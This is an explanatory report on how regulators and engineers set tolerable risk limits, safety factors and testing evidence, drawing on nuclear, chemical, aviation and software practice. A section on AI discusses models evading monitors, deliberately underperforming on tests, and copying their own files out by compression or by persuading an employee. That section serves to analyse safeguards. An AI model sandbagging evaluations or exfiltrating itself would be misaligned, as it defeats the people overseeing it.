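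If the dike can be built to any height, the optimal yearly chance of a flood is *rk/(aV)*, where *r* is the interest rate, *k* is the cost per metre, *V* is the damage from a flood, and *a* is the rate at which the chance falls with height. In this example, *a* is 2.3 per metre and the optimal chance is about 1 in 58,000 per year. Doubling the value of what lies behind the dike halves that chance.

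The main objection to this method is that it sets no ceiling on anyone's risk. A poor district with little property has a low *V*, so the formula gives its residents a lower dike and more floods. Cost-benefit analysis tests whether the people who gain could compensate those who lose, but doesn't require them to do so. In France, according to HSE, the state power company compensates communities near its reactors with cheaper electricity and subsidised amenities. HSE deals with the objection by first setting an upper limit on risk and using cost-benefit comparisons only below it.

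Costs also explain why HSE has been stricter about new developments than existing ones. It generally advises against building homes near a chemical plant if a resident's risk would exceed 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of its limit for the public. Refusing permission for new homes costs little compared with moving a plant or making it safer once people live next to it.

Tolerable levels are also political. HSE describes its boundaries as the outcome of "much deliberation and negotiation" with the people and industries concerned. Negotiation gives a limit legitimacy that calculation can't, but the result depends on who takes part, and future generations and people in other countries usually don't. It also depends on which accidents have happened recently. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for adventure centres, even though the historical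 death rate was low and regulators normally reserved licensing for dangers such as explosives and asbestos.

People also disagree about who should do the negotiating. The taskforce's final report, Fingleton's (2025) *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, recommends that the government, rather than individual regulators, define a national standard for tolerable risk, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The government has agreed to adopt all the recommendations and expects to finish by the end of 2027, as reported in Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*.

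### F-N curves

Limits on the risk to one person are a poor guide to the risk of accidents that kill many people. If someone builds a supermarket near a chemical plant, each shopper is there for only an hour or so a week and faces very little risk, but an accident on a busy afternoon could kill hundreds. The safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues report in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (2018) that companies often confuse the two kinds of risk. Some assume that if a risk of 1 in 100,000 is tolerable for one person, the limit must be 1 in a million when ten people are exposed. But an individual's limit doesn't change with the number of other people in danger, so a company needs a separate limit for the risk to the group.

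Regulators usually express that limit as a line on an F-N curve, a graph of how often accidents that kill N or more people are expected. Suppose that at one site, a fire that kills 20 people is expected once in 4,000 years, and a gas leak that kills 200 is expected once in 50,000 years. Both accidents kill at least 20 people, so accidents of that size or larger are expected about once in 3,700 years. Only the leak kills at least 200, so accidents that large are expected once in 50,000 years. The site passes if its curve stays below the limit line at every value of N.

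HSE's line began with Canvey Island, a cluster of oil, gas and chemical installations on the Thames. After an HSE study led to safety improvements there, the estimated chance of an accident killing or seriously injuring more than 1,500 people was about 1 in 5,000 a year, which ministers judged just tolerable. A later committee on the transport of dangerous substances took the Canvey limit to be 500 deaths at the same frequency. In 2001 HSE cited Canvey again, but set its limit at 50 deaths for that frequency. HSE published only that one point, and its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, extended it into a line for chemical sites. On a line of that kind, a limit of 50 deaths is ten times stricter than one of 500, although regulators derived both from Canvey.

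### How much worse is a larger accident?

The slope of the line determines how fast the permitted frequency falls as accidents get larger. With both axes marked in powers of ten, a slope of -1, which HSE used for chemical sites, means that accidents ten times as deadly must be ten times rarer. With a slope of -2, they must be 100 times rarer. Gordon and colleagues report that the Netherlands applies this steeper slope to nuclear accidents that kill more than ten people, with a limit of 0.001 divided by N² a year.

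| Deaths in one accident | British line for chemical sites | Dutch nuclear rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 2.5 million a year |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in a billion a year |

Multiplying deaths by frequency gives 0.01 a year in every row of the British column. In the Dutch column the product falls from 0.00001 at 100 deaths to 0.000001 at 1,000.

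The site in the earlier example meets the British line, which allows accidents that kill at least 20 people once in 2,000 years and accidents that kill at least 200 once in 20,000 years. A Dutch nuclear site with the same risks would exceed the Dutch limit by a factor of about 100 for accidents that kill at least 20 people and about 800 for those that kill at least 200.

Britain sets two levels for the yearly chance of an accident at a nuclear site that kills 100 people. New facilities should meet the basic level of 1 in 100,000, and the objective is 1 in 10 million. The basic level is ten times stricter than the line for chemical sites, and the objective equals the Dutch limit for the same number of deaths. However, the Dutch rule counts only deaths from the direct effects of high radiation doses. It leaves out deaths from cancers that appear years later, which would probably be most of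 the deaths from a serious nuclear accident.

With a slope of -1, each tenfold increase in accident size adds the same number of expected deaths. If a site's risks lie exactly along HSE's line, accidents killing between 10 and 100 people cause about 0.023 expected deaths a year, and those killing between 100 and 1,000 cause another 0.023. The total therefore depends on the largest accident the site could have. With a slope of -2, each tenfold increase adds only a tenth as much as the one before, so the total soon levels off.

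The case for a steeper slope is that a disaster does more harm than separate accidents that kill the same number of people. HSE's 1992 edition mentions abandoned land, lost electricity, widespread fear and doubts about who was responsible for safety. One could accept all this and still reject the steeper slope, counting the extra harm directly instead. If a chemical explosion and a reactor accident each killed 100 people, a rule based on N² would treat them alike, even though only the reactor accident would leave land unusable for decades.

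A steeper slope can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a regulator can afford only one of two measures. The first removes a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills ten people, which prevents 0.01 expected deaths a year. The second removes a 1 in 1,000,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000, which prevents 0.001. If the regulator weights accidents by the square of the deaths, the second measure looks ten times better, although it saves a tenth as many lives on average.

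HSE's guidance for chemical sites based its criterion on expected deaths, without an explicit mathematical penalty for accidents that kill more people, because research had questioned such penalties. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025), a forum post that collects safety limits from many industries, reports that US dam guidelines also use a slope of -1.

### Aviation's one in a billion

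Aviation regulators derived their limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition from the accident record. According to FAA guidance, serious accidents had been happening about once every million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that systems in new designs should do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per 10 million flight hours and divided that allowance among an assumed 100 failure conditions.

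Regulators assumed the figure of 100 failure conditions rather than counting them on an actual aircraft. If a modern airliner had 1,000, each occurring at the maximum allowed rate, its systems would cause an accident once in a million hours, ten times as often as intended. Regulators also started from the safety record airlines had already achieved, so the limit shares a weakness with Starr's method. It reflects the risk passengers already tolerated, and regulators did not separately ask whether that was safe enough.

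The limit gets stricter with severity, but only up to a point. In the scale that Zamalloa-Chion reproduces, a failure that could kill or seriously injure a few people may have a probability of between one in 10 million and one in a billion per flight hour, while one that could kill many must be rarer than one in a billion. That last limit is the same for a large aircraft with 50 people on board and one with 500, though a crash of the second could kill ten times as many.

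### What the criteria take for granted

All these limits depend on records of past accidents or equipment failures. HSE could set a limit for workers because thousands of people had died in ordinary jobs, and aviation regulators could divide up an accident rate because enough crashes had happened to measure one. Both can correct their figures as more accidents happen. Even for rare events such as a disaster at Canvey Island, engineers had records of similar equipment failing elsewhere.

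The criteria also rely on outside help being available. British nuclear operators must prepare emergency plans with the police, hospitals and fire services, and the most exposed person's risk is lower than the basic calculation suggests, partly because they would be evacuated. At Chernobyl, the authorities could move people to places that were still habitable. If a disaster reached everywhere at once, there would be nowhere to send people and nobody outside the affected area to organise an evacuation.

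Finally, these calculations depend on most people surviving. Cost-benefit analysis requires that those who gain could compensate those who lose. The 1 in 10,000 risk that a society tolerates is a risk to each of its members, most of whom will be alive next year to enjoy the benefit and to object if the regulator was wrong. F-N lines were drawn for accidents that kill tens, hundreds or thousands of people in a country of millions. Anyone who extends them to human extinction, as some proposals for AI do, has to either assume that the last death counts for no more than the first or choose a steeper slope with no accident record to guide the choice.

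When a hazard is too unfamiliar for anyone to estimate its likelihood, assessors instead assume that the event will happen and concentrate on its consequences, according to HSE. In 1992 the agency thought it likely that no benefit would persuade people to accept a major nuclear disaster they knew was coming, unless it spared them an even greater misfortune.

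## Safety factors and safety margins in engineering

Engineers have long guarded against failure, even when they can't estimate its probability, by making things stronger than they think necessary. They express the extra strength as a safety factor (a ratio) or a safety margin (a difference). Most structural rules use factors, but Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, gives the minimum distance between aircraft in flight as an example of a margin.

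In *Safety Factors and Exposure Limits*, Hansson (2010) defines a safety factor as the largest burden that people believe a system can take without damage, divided by the largest burden they allow. This definition applies to poisons as well as structures. People may be wrong about what a system can take, so a factor of 2 on paper may be smaller or larger in reality.

Aerospace engineers use "margin of safety" more narrowly, to mean the strength left over after applying the required safety factor (Raju, Stadler and colleagues, *White Paper on Factors of Safety*, written for NASA, 2012). Suppose a part must carry up to 100 tonnes and the required factor is 1.5, so it must be able to hold 150 tonnes. If it can hold 165 tonnes, its margin of safety is 165/150 − 1, or 10%. With a margin of zero, the part would still have its full safety factor of 1.5.

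### Aircraft

According to Hansson's 2006 paper, the term "safety factor" goes back at least to an 1858 engineering manual by W.J.M. Rankine. In 1900 Wilbur Wright told his father that he was building a flying machine to hold about five times his weight, as Muller and Schmid (1978) recount in *Factor of Safety*, a history for the US Air Force.

By the 1920s American designers assumed that their aircraft had a safety factor of about 2. Muller and Schmid call this assumption more of an opinion, because it rested on limited records of how pilots usually flew. In 1924 the army pilot James Doolittle pulled a fighter up so sharply that it bore 7.8 times its own weight. Its designers had planned for 8.5 times, so its actual safety factor in that manoeuvre was about 1.09.

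The US Army Air Corps adopted a factor of 1.5 for aircraft tails in 1930 and made it a general requirement in 1934. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, explain that aircraft with roughly this factor were already flying safely. Raju and colleagues call the figure "arbitrary" and link it to an aluminium alloy that broke at 1.5 times the stress at which it began to bend permanently. Zipay and colleagues reject that link and give the alloy's ratio as 1.72 for ordinary sheet. In both accounts, the figure came from experience rather than a calculation of risk. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) still sets 1.5 for large aircraft.

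NASA uses a safety factor of 1.4 for most metal spacecraft structures. Air Force engineers chose it for one spaceplane's booster, along with a second factor of 1.1 against permanent bending. Later NASA programmes kept only the 1.4 factor.

Zipay and colleagues use a simple model to estimate the effect of lowering the safety factor from 1.5 to 1.4. The model assumes that loads follow a bell curve and that every part is exactly as strong as the rules require. If the largest load designers plan for is three standard deviations above the mean, the lower factor raises the chance of an overload from about 1 in 294,000 to 1 in 75,000. It also saves about 4% of the structure's weight. NASA made up for some of the lost strength by other means, such as updating the flight software for conditions on launch day.

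### Poisons

In 1954 two US Food and Drug Administration toxicologists, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, proposed a safety factor of 100 for food additives. They divided the relevant harmless dose in animals, per kilogram of body weight, by 100 to get an acceptable daily intake for people. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* notes that toxicologists now often explain the 100 as a factor of ten for differences between animals and people, multiplied by a factor of ten for differences among people.

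Regulators have since added more factors, which Clausen and Cantwell (2007) list in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*. Suppose rats show no harm from 50 milligrams per kilogram a day in a 90-day study. A regulator might divide that dose by ten for the difference between rats and people, by ten again for unusually sensitive people, and by five because the study was short. The permitted dose is then 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day. Better knowledge usually allows smaller factors, but Clausen and Cantwell point out that it could also require a larger one if it showed that people are much more sensitive than rats.

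How much a safety factor of 100 reduces risk depends on how the risk changes with the dose. A hundredth of the dose carries a hundredth of the risk if risk is proportional to dose, but a ten-thousandth if risk rises with the square of the dose. Toxicologists never know this relationship at very low doses, so they can't say exactly how much the factor reduces the risk.

### From a margin to a probability

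For structures, engineers can sometimes convert a margin into a probability of failure. They treat both the strength *R* and the load *S* as uncertain. If the two are independent and follow bell curves, then *R* − *S* does too, and the structure fails when *R* − *S* falls below zero. The reliability index, β, counts how many standard deviations separate the average of *R* − *S* from zero:

β = (mean of *R* − mean of *S*) / √(variance of *R* + variance of *S*)

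If two types of cable each have an average strength of 20 tonnes and an average load of 10 tonnes, both have a safety factor of 2 and a safety margin of 10 tonnes.

| | Standard deviation of strength | Standard deviation of load | β | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady cable | 1.5 tonnes | 2 tonnes | 10/2.5 = 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| Variable cable | 4 tonnes | 3 tonnes | 10/5 = 2 | 1 in 44 |

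The second cable is about 700 times more likely to fail.

The probability of failure also depends on the shape of the curves. If the steady cable's strength and load follow slightly lopsided lognormal curves with the same averages and standard deviations, the chance of failure is about 1 in 2,500 instead of 1 in 32,000. The two kinds of curve nearly coincide in the middle, where almost all measurements fall, so a few dozen tests could easily be too few to distinguish them. Hansson cites this problem as a major reason engineers often use safety factors even for variations they would prefer to treat as probabilities.

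European building codes combine the two methods. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, reports that the Eurocode sets a standard target of β = 3.8 over a 50-year working life, a failure probability of about 1 in 14,000. The target is 4.3 where a collapse would do great harm and 3.3 where it would do little. Vrouwenvelder complains that the code doesn't indicate whether the target is meant to save money or lives.

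Most designers never calculate β. The people who write the codes work it out in advance for typical structures, and turn the result into separate factors for load and strength. Suppose strength has a standard deviation of 10% of its average, and load 20%. With typical weights of 0.8 for strength and 0.7 for load, the method works as follows:

- The design strength is 1 − 0.8 × 3.8 × 0.10, or 70% of the average. Codes start from a cautious value that 95% of the material exceeds, here 84% of the average, so the designer divides that value by 1.20.
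- The design load is 1 + 0.7 × 3.8 × 0.20, or 153% of the average, so the designer multiplies the average load by 1.53.

A structure that just meets the code has an average strength 2.2 times its average load, and its reliability index (β) is about 4.0, slightly above the target. Separate factors allow the code to set a larger margin for snow, which varies a lot, than for the weight of the building itself.

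### What a factor protects against

In standard accounts of structural engineering, Hansson writes, safety factors should cover five sources of failure: higher loads than expected, worse materials than expected, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways it could fail, and human error. Engineers can often describe variation in loads and materials with probabilities. The other three are mistakes in the theory or in how people apply it, and Hansson doubts that anyone could correct a calculation for the possibility that it is wrong.

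NASA engineers disagree about what the aircraft safety factor covers. Zipay and colleagues say it covers loads above the planned maximum, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts that come out slightly thinner than designed, but not faulty analysis, variation in materials or poor design. Raju and colleagues say it covers the limits of the analysis but not uncertainty about outside loads.

Extra strength helps whatever the cause of the problem, so the disagreement is about what engineers may rely on it for. If two teams rely on the same reserve for different problems, it may not cover both. A part with a safety factor of 1.5 survives if the load is 30% higher than planned, or if its true strength is 20% lower than calculated. If both happen, the ratio of strength to load is 1.5 × 0.8/1.3, or about 0.92, and the part breaks.

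A safety factor also protects only against failures that extra strength can resist. On the first Space Shuttle flight, the pressure wave from the igniting boosters had an unexpected frequency that matched one of the orbiter's natural bending frequencies. The wave buckled a strut, but the crew survived. In 1991, a thrust reverser, which slows an aircraft after landing, accidentally deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767. The aircraft broke up and all 223 people on board died, although this type of aircraft met the usual strength rules.

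### Whether probabilities should replace factors

Critics have argued for decades that engineers should set a failure probability directly. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that because strength and load both vary, their ratio has a range of values, and no single value has any engineering significance. Raju and colleagues add that using the same safety factor for every part produces uneven reliability, so a vehicle may carry extra weight where it does no good. Bakker and Vrijling, in *Probabilistic Design of Sea Defences*, compared Dutch guidelines for dikes and dunes with a probabilistic method. In their illustrative calculations, failure probabilities differed by a factor of 1,000, though they admitted that the method wasn't yet ready for use.

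Engineers can't easily learn from experience that a safety factor was badly chosen. Most structures never collapse, so engineers generally don't know how much reserve strength their structures have, as *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* points out. A factor twice as large as necessary and one that is barely sufficient can both result in decades without a collapse.

*Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) argues that engineers need both. Probabilistic assessment helps engineers prioritize dangers and compare safety measures. In most applications, though, too much is uncertain for it to yield an objective probability of failure, and safety factors are indispensable for dangers that nobody can give a meaningful probability. Hansson (2006) imagines a ship so unlikely to sink that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per expected life saved.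 He would install them anyway because the calculation may be wrong.

The possibility of an unknown error is a good reason to have some reserve, but it supports a safety factor of 2 and a factor of 10 equally well. In practice, engineers choose the factor by looking at how similar structures have performed, so it allows for roughly as much error as past designs contained. They can't do this for a new kind of technology, because it has no such record.

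Some engineers reply that factors needn't be arbitrary. *Safety standards of flood defenses* derives them from a wider analysis of flood risk, much as the Eurocode derives them from β. *Safety Factors and Probability in Structural Design* (1969) proposed setting an allowable risk and adding a separate factor for imperfect knowledge. Without that separate factor, an engineer who calculates that 1.3 is enough for ordinary variation in load and strength may be tempted to cut a factor of 1.5 to 1.3, and would then lose whatever protection the old factor gave against errors in the theory.

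### When a margin means something

All these methods assume that load and strength are measured on the same scale, so that a load of 10 tonnes, for example, can be subtracted from a strength of 20 tonnes.

Safety factors also assume that failure becomes steadily more likely as the load increases, so that staying further below the danger point is always safer. Clausen and Cantwell identify the same assumption in toxicology, that a smaller dose is never more dangerous than a larger one. It fails for iodine, because people need small amounts of it and could become ill if their intake were limited to the largest harmless dose divided by 1,000. It can also fail for a structure that resonates, since a weak force at its resonant frequency may do more damage than a strong force at another frequency.

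Finally, the load must not adapt to the defence. Hansson cites evidence that drivers with better brakes drove faster or braked later, which used up some of the added safety. Deliberate attack is worse, and Vrouwenvelder sets aside vandalism and terrorism because the people responsible generally aim for a load greater than the structure can resist. The variable cable's 1 in 44 chance of failure holds only if loads and cables are paired at random. Someone who wanted a cable to break could test 100 of them and choose the weakest, which would hold about 10 tonnes on average. That equals the average load, so the 10-tonne margin would be gone.

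### Testing the idea on AI

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should include a "safety margin" when they judge risks. This would be a margin in the engineering sense only if they compared a system's capabilities with what its safeguards can withstand.

Common measures don't allow the comparison. Suppose a model solves 70% of a set of hacking problems, and its monitoring software catches 95% of simulated attacks. The 25-point difference means nothing, because the first figure is a share of problems and the second is a share of attacks. A model that solved 90% of the problems might be no better at evading the monitor, or might evade it every time.

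Developers can get closer to measuring safeguards and model ability on a common scale by having people attack the safeguards. Suppose skilled testers need 400 hours to get past the monitor, and the model can complete tasks that take such people up to 40 hours. The safety factor would seem to be 10. But the model might find a quicker method that the testers missed, or 1,000 copies of it might divide up the work. Harm also may not grow steadily with ability, since a less capable system could cause an accident that a more capable one would avoid.

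The measurement could also mislead. Weighing a crate does not change its weight, but a system that recognised a test could deliberately do badly. Its measured ability might then fall as its real ability rose, making the safety margin appear to grow while the danger increased.

Physical limits on a system come closest to meeting the conditions. Suppose a developer worries that a model will copy itself to an outside computer. The model's files take up 2,000 gigabytes, the only outside connection carries at most one gigabyte a day, and staff check what has left every 20 days. At most 20 gigabytes can leave between checks, which gives a safety factor of 100. Load and capacity are both amounts of data, a smaller leak puts less of the model outside, and the model can't speed up the connection.

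The factor is still only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. If the system could compress its files to a tenth of their size, the factor would fall to 10. If it persuaded an employee to carry the files out on a disk, the limit on the connection wouldn't matter. Developers can add a limit for each route they think of, and layers of defence may stop some attempts they didn't foresee. With a superintelligence, though, they would be trying to anticipate every route when the system is much better than they are at finding new ones.

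## How much evidence shows that a small risk limit is met

Engineers can also estimate a new machine's risk of failure by running it many times and counting the failures. More runs make the estimate more reliable. Suppose engineers at a chemical plant are choosing between two shutdown valves. The first failed once in 1,000 tests and the second failed 100 times in 100,000, so the best estimate for both is one failure in 1,000 uses. But at 95% confidence, the tests show only that the first valve fails at most once in about 210 uses, while the second fails at most once in about 850. If the plant's limit is one failure in 500 uses, there is enough evidence to show that the second valve meets it, but not the first.

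### The rule of three

For the most dangerous systems, regulators hope to see no failures at all during testing. Suppose a system fails with the same probability *p* on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the limit that a clean record supports at 95% confidence, we look for the value of *p* that would have given such a record only a 5% chance:

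(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If *n* trials produce no failures, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. The aviation rule on material strength follows the same arithmetic, since 3 divided by its 299 specimens is about 1%.

Raising the confidence level requires fewer extra trials than making the limit stricter. Going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the number of failure-free trials needed from about 3 divided by the risk limit to about 4.6 divided by the limit, an increase of about 50%. Making the limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many trials.

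Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% describes how hard the test would be for a bad system to pass, not the probability that this system is good. If a regulator tested 1,000 designs that were all slightly worse than the limit, about 50 would pass, and all 50 would be unsafe. The test also rejects good systems. A design with a failure rate of a third of the limit has a 63% chance of failing at least once during the test.

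Regulators used the accident record to set aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition at one in a billion per flight hour. Showing by testing alone that a system meets this limit would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or 340 years for a thousand copies running day and night.

Even much looser limits are hard to test. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013, so self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show that they were at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, according to a RAND Corporation calculation cited by Strigini (2021).

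### Why software is especially hard to test

In 1993 two papers argued that no feasible amount of testing could show that software met such limits. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system allowed a one in a billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A single copy that just met this limit would run for more than a million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies tested together, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. Butler and Finelli noted that budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

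They also considered whether engineers could test a program, fix each bug and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Estimates for the six programs in the experiment ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

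Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why debugging improves reliability more and more slowly. Testers tend to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new bug, and being confident that it hasn't may require another long run without failures.

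Engineers can often test a mechanical part by overloading it, since a part that survives twice the expected load will probably survive the normal one. But software usually fails because of a particular combination of inputs, so surviving a heavy workload is little evidence that it will handle a light but unusual one.

Redundancy can support a very low estimate of risk, but the estimate depends on assuming that failures are independent. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the chance of a system failure is about one in 100 million per hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that without the independence assumption, it could be as high as one in 100 per hour.

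There is good evidence against that assumption. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that one team's program gets wrong is more likely to be one that another team's program gets wrong too. Even a long test could easily miss shared failures. If versions fail together once in 10 million hours on average, a century of testing has about a 92% chance of showing none.

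Littlewood and Strigini think that good engineers might build highly reliable software, but that nobody would know they had succeeded until it had run for a very long time. Neither paper claims that such software is impossible.

### How aircraft and trains get approval anyway

Since regulators can't demand such tests, they mostly check how companies develop the software. The aviation standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software, known as Level A, and 26 for the much less critical Level D, according to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014). Reviewers check, for example, that the code matches its written requirements. An earlier version of the standard set no numerical limits on software errors because no available method could show with enough confidence that a program met them.

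Railways face even stricter limits. Littlewood and Strigini cite a processor for urban trains whose chance of failure had to be below one in a trillion per hour. Testing that would take about 340 million years. Standards for railway signalling and industrial electronics also allow companies to use a record of safe use as evidence.

British nuclear guidelines barred assessors from assuming that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs better protection than that has to add a separate safety system. This lowers the reliability that engineers have to demonstrate for the software, but they must still check that one event can't disable both systems.

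Littlewood and Strigini criticized aviation's approach, which they paraphrased as requiring a very low failure probability and then, since nobody could prove that it had been met, accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification". In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they found that users of IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, still disagreed about what following its recommended practices proved. Meanwhile, some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was allowed to fail only once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for Sizewell B.

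Littlewood and Strigini argue that probabilities are hard to avoid in software safety, because anyone who claims that one set of practices is safer than another is making a claim about how often accidents will happen. They are replying to engineers who consider such numbers a waste of effort and a temptation to self-deception, and want to stop using them for software.

Rushby and colleagues offer a theory of why the aviation method may work despite these problems. Careful development gives reviewers some confidence that the software has no serious faults at all, and a program without faults never fails, however long it runs. If *P* is the probability that the software is fault-free and *q* is the chance that a faulty program fails on a given flight, the chance of surviving *n* flights is:

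*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If reviewers are 99% sure that the software is fault-free, the chance of no failure is at least 99% over any number of flights. Test flights give some protection against the remaining 1%. If the aircraft makes 1,000 test flights without a software failure, a very faulty program would probably have failed already, and a slightly faulty one would probably survive the next 1,000 flights too. The worst case is a program with a 50% chance of failing in every 1,000 flights. In that case, the chance that the software is faulty, passes the tests and fails in the next 1,000 flights is 1% × 50% × 50%, or 0.25%. After 2,000 clean flights, the same bound covers the next 2,000, so it can cover more flights as the fleet grows.

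Rushby and colleagues presented this as a theory to test. Nobody had established what value of *P* the standard justifies, so they proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems would ever fail because of a given kind of fault. Reviewers can also be badly wrong about a particular system. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024).

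### How prior belief shortens the testing

Bayesian inference combines this kind of background confidence with test results. An assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the results. When tests produce few or no failures, the updated probabilities depend heavily on the prior, much of which most assessors would have to invent.

In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the part of their prior belief that they can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below one in a million". The method then considers every complete prior that fits this statement and reports the least favourable result (Salako and Muhammad, 2025, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*).

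Zhao and colleagues applied it to a self-driving car. The developer aims to make the car 100 times safer than a human driver, and the regulator wants 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as one. After a clean record, the least favourable prior allows only two possibilities, which are that the car just meets the developer's goal or that it is very slightly worse than a human. If θ is the prior confidence that the car meets the goal, *g* is the goal, *L* is the regulator's limit and *n* is the number of miles without a fatal accident, then:

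odds that the car is safe enough = θ/(1 − θ) × e^((*L* − *g*)*n*)

Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts at 90% has odds of 9 to 1, so the evidence from driving only has to roughly double them. One who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9, so the evidence has to multiply them by 171. Zhao and colleagues calculated the mileage for these two cases, and the other two rows use the same formula.

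| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles needed without a fatal accident |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who is 95% sure beforehand doesn't need to test the car. For anyone less sure, the number of test miles needed still depends heavily on the prior, so a regulator who accepts 69 million miles as enough is also accepting the developer's reasons for being 90% sure before testing.

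Even a strong prior doesn't make aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours testable. If engineers aimed for software 100 times better than the limit, and were 90% sure they had achieved it, they would still need about 755 million failure-free hours to show that the limit is met. That is 86,000 years of testing, compared with 340,000 without the prior.

Assessors could base the prior on how often similar systems, developed in the same way, turned out to be safe. Littlewood and Strigini show how slowly this builds confidence. If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). That chance reaches 90% after eight successes and 99% after 98. Each earlier system must also have run long enough to show that it was a success, and there is no accepted way to measure whether the new system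 is similar enough to count.

With only the prior described above, the method also cannot support a claim that the car is safer than the developer's goal, however far the car drives without a failure. When failures do occur, the method can require many more miles than ordinary statistics. For a limit about 20% stricter than the human rate, Zhao and colleagues found that a fleet with 43 fatal accidents would need about 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion under ordinary statistics.

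Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior that is conservative for one question may not be conservative for another, and Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing it can make a system look too safe. The calculations also assume independent trials, and Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can change the results significantly. If a developer runs 10 million trials in batches of 1,000, and all the trials in a batch succeed or fail together, the developer has only 10,000 independent trials. These support a limit of 3 in 10,000 rather than 3 in 10 million.

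### Putting a number on a safety case

AI developers have proposed justifying their decisions with safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case can combine test results with other evidence, but someone still has to judge how much confidence the whole argument deserves.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate this in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, for an argument that an AI system would not create unacceptable risks of cyberattack. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for checking the logic of a case, searching for objections and then assigning a probability to each part.

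The paper examines one small part of the argument, the claim that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. Staff would have one day to detect the attack, five to update the safety case and one to shut the system down. The paper assigns these steps illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, which give a 43% chance that all three succeed if the steps are independent. Doubts about the assumptions linking the evidence to the claim reduce this to about 20%. A more cautious method, which adds up all the doubts, gives zero.

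The paper then works backwards from a target of 95%. Each of the fragment's seven components, counting the linking assumptions, would need a probability of about 99.3%. By the same arithmetic, each component of a full case with 100 components would need about 99.95%. According to the paper, even 99.3% would be very hard to justify, particularly for claims about future events.

Part of the difficulty comes from the method, because adding an uncertain claim always lowers the total. A thorough case may therefore score worse than one that leaves its assumptions unstated. Developers could raise the total by finding two separate arguments for the same claim, but they would then have to show that the arguments don't share a weakness, much as the software teams had to show that their programs didn't fail together.

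Barrett and colleagues also tried to make the individual probabilities less subjective. They used a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts makes estimates and revises them after discussion, but had language models play the experts. Other people can repeat this procedure and read the models' reasoning. But if the models share a blind spot, repeating the procedure will produce the same mistake.

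The paper found that searching for objections could improve a safety case even when the final number was unreliable. It recommends that outsiders take part, and mentions a review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who created Assurance 2.0, advise using its probabilities mainly for less critical systems.

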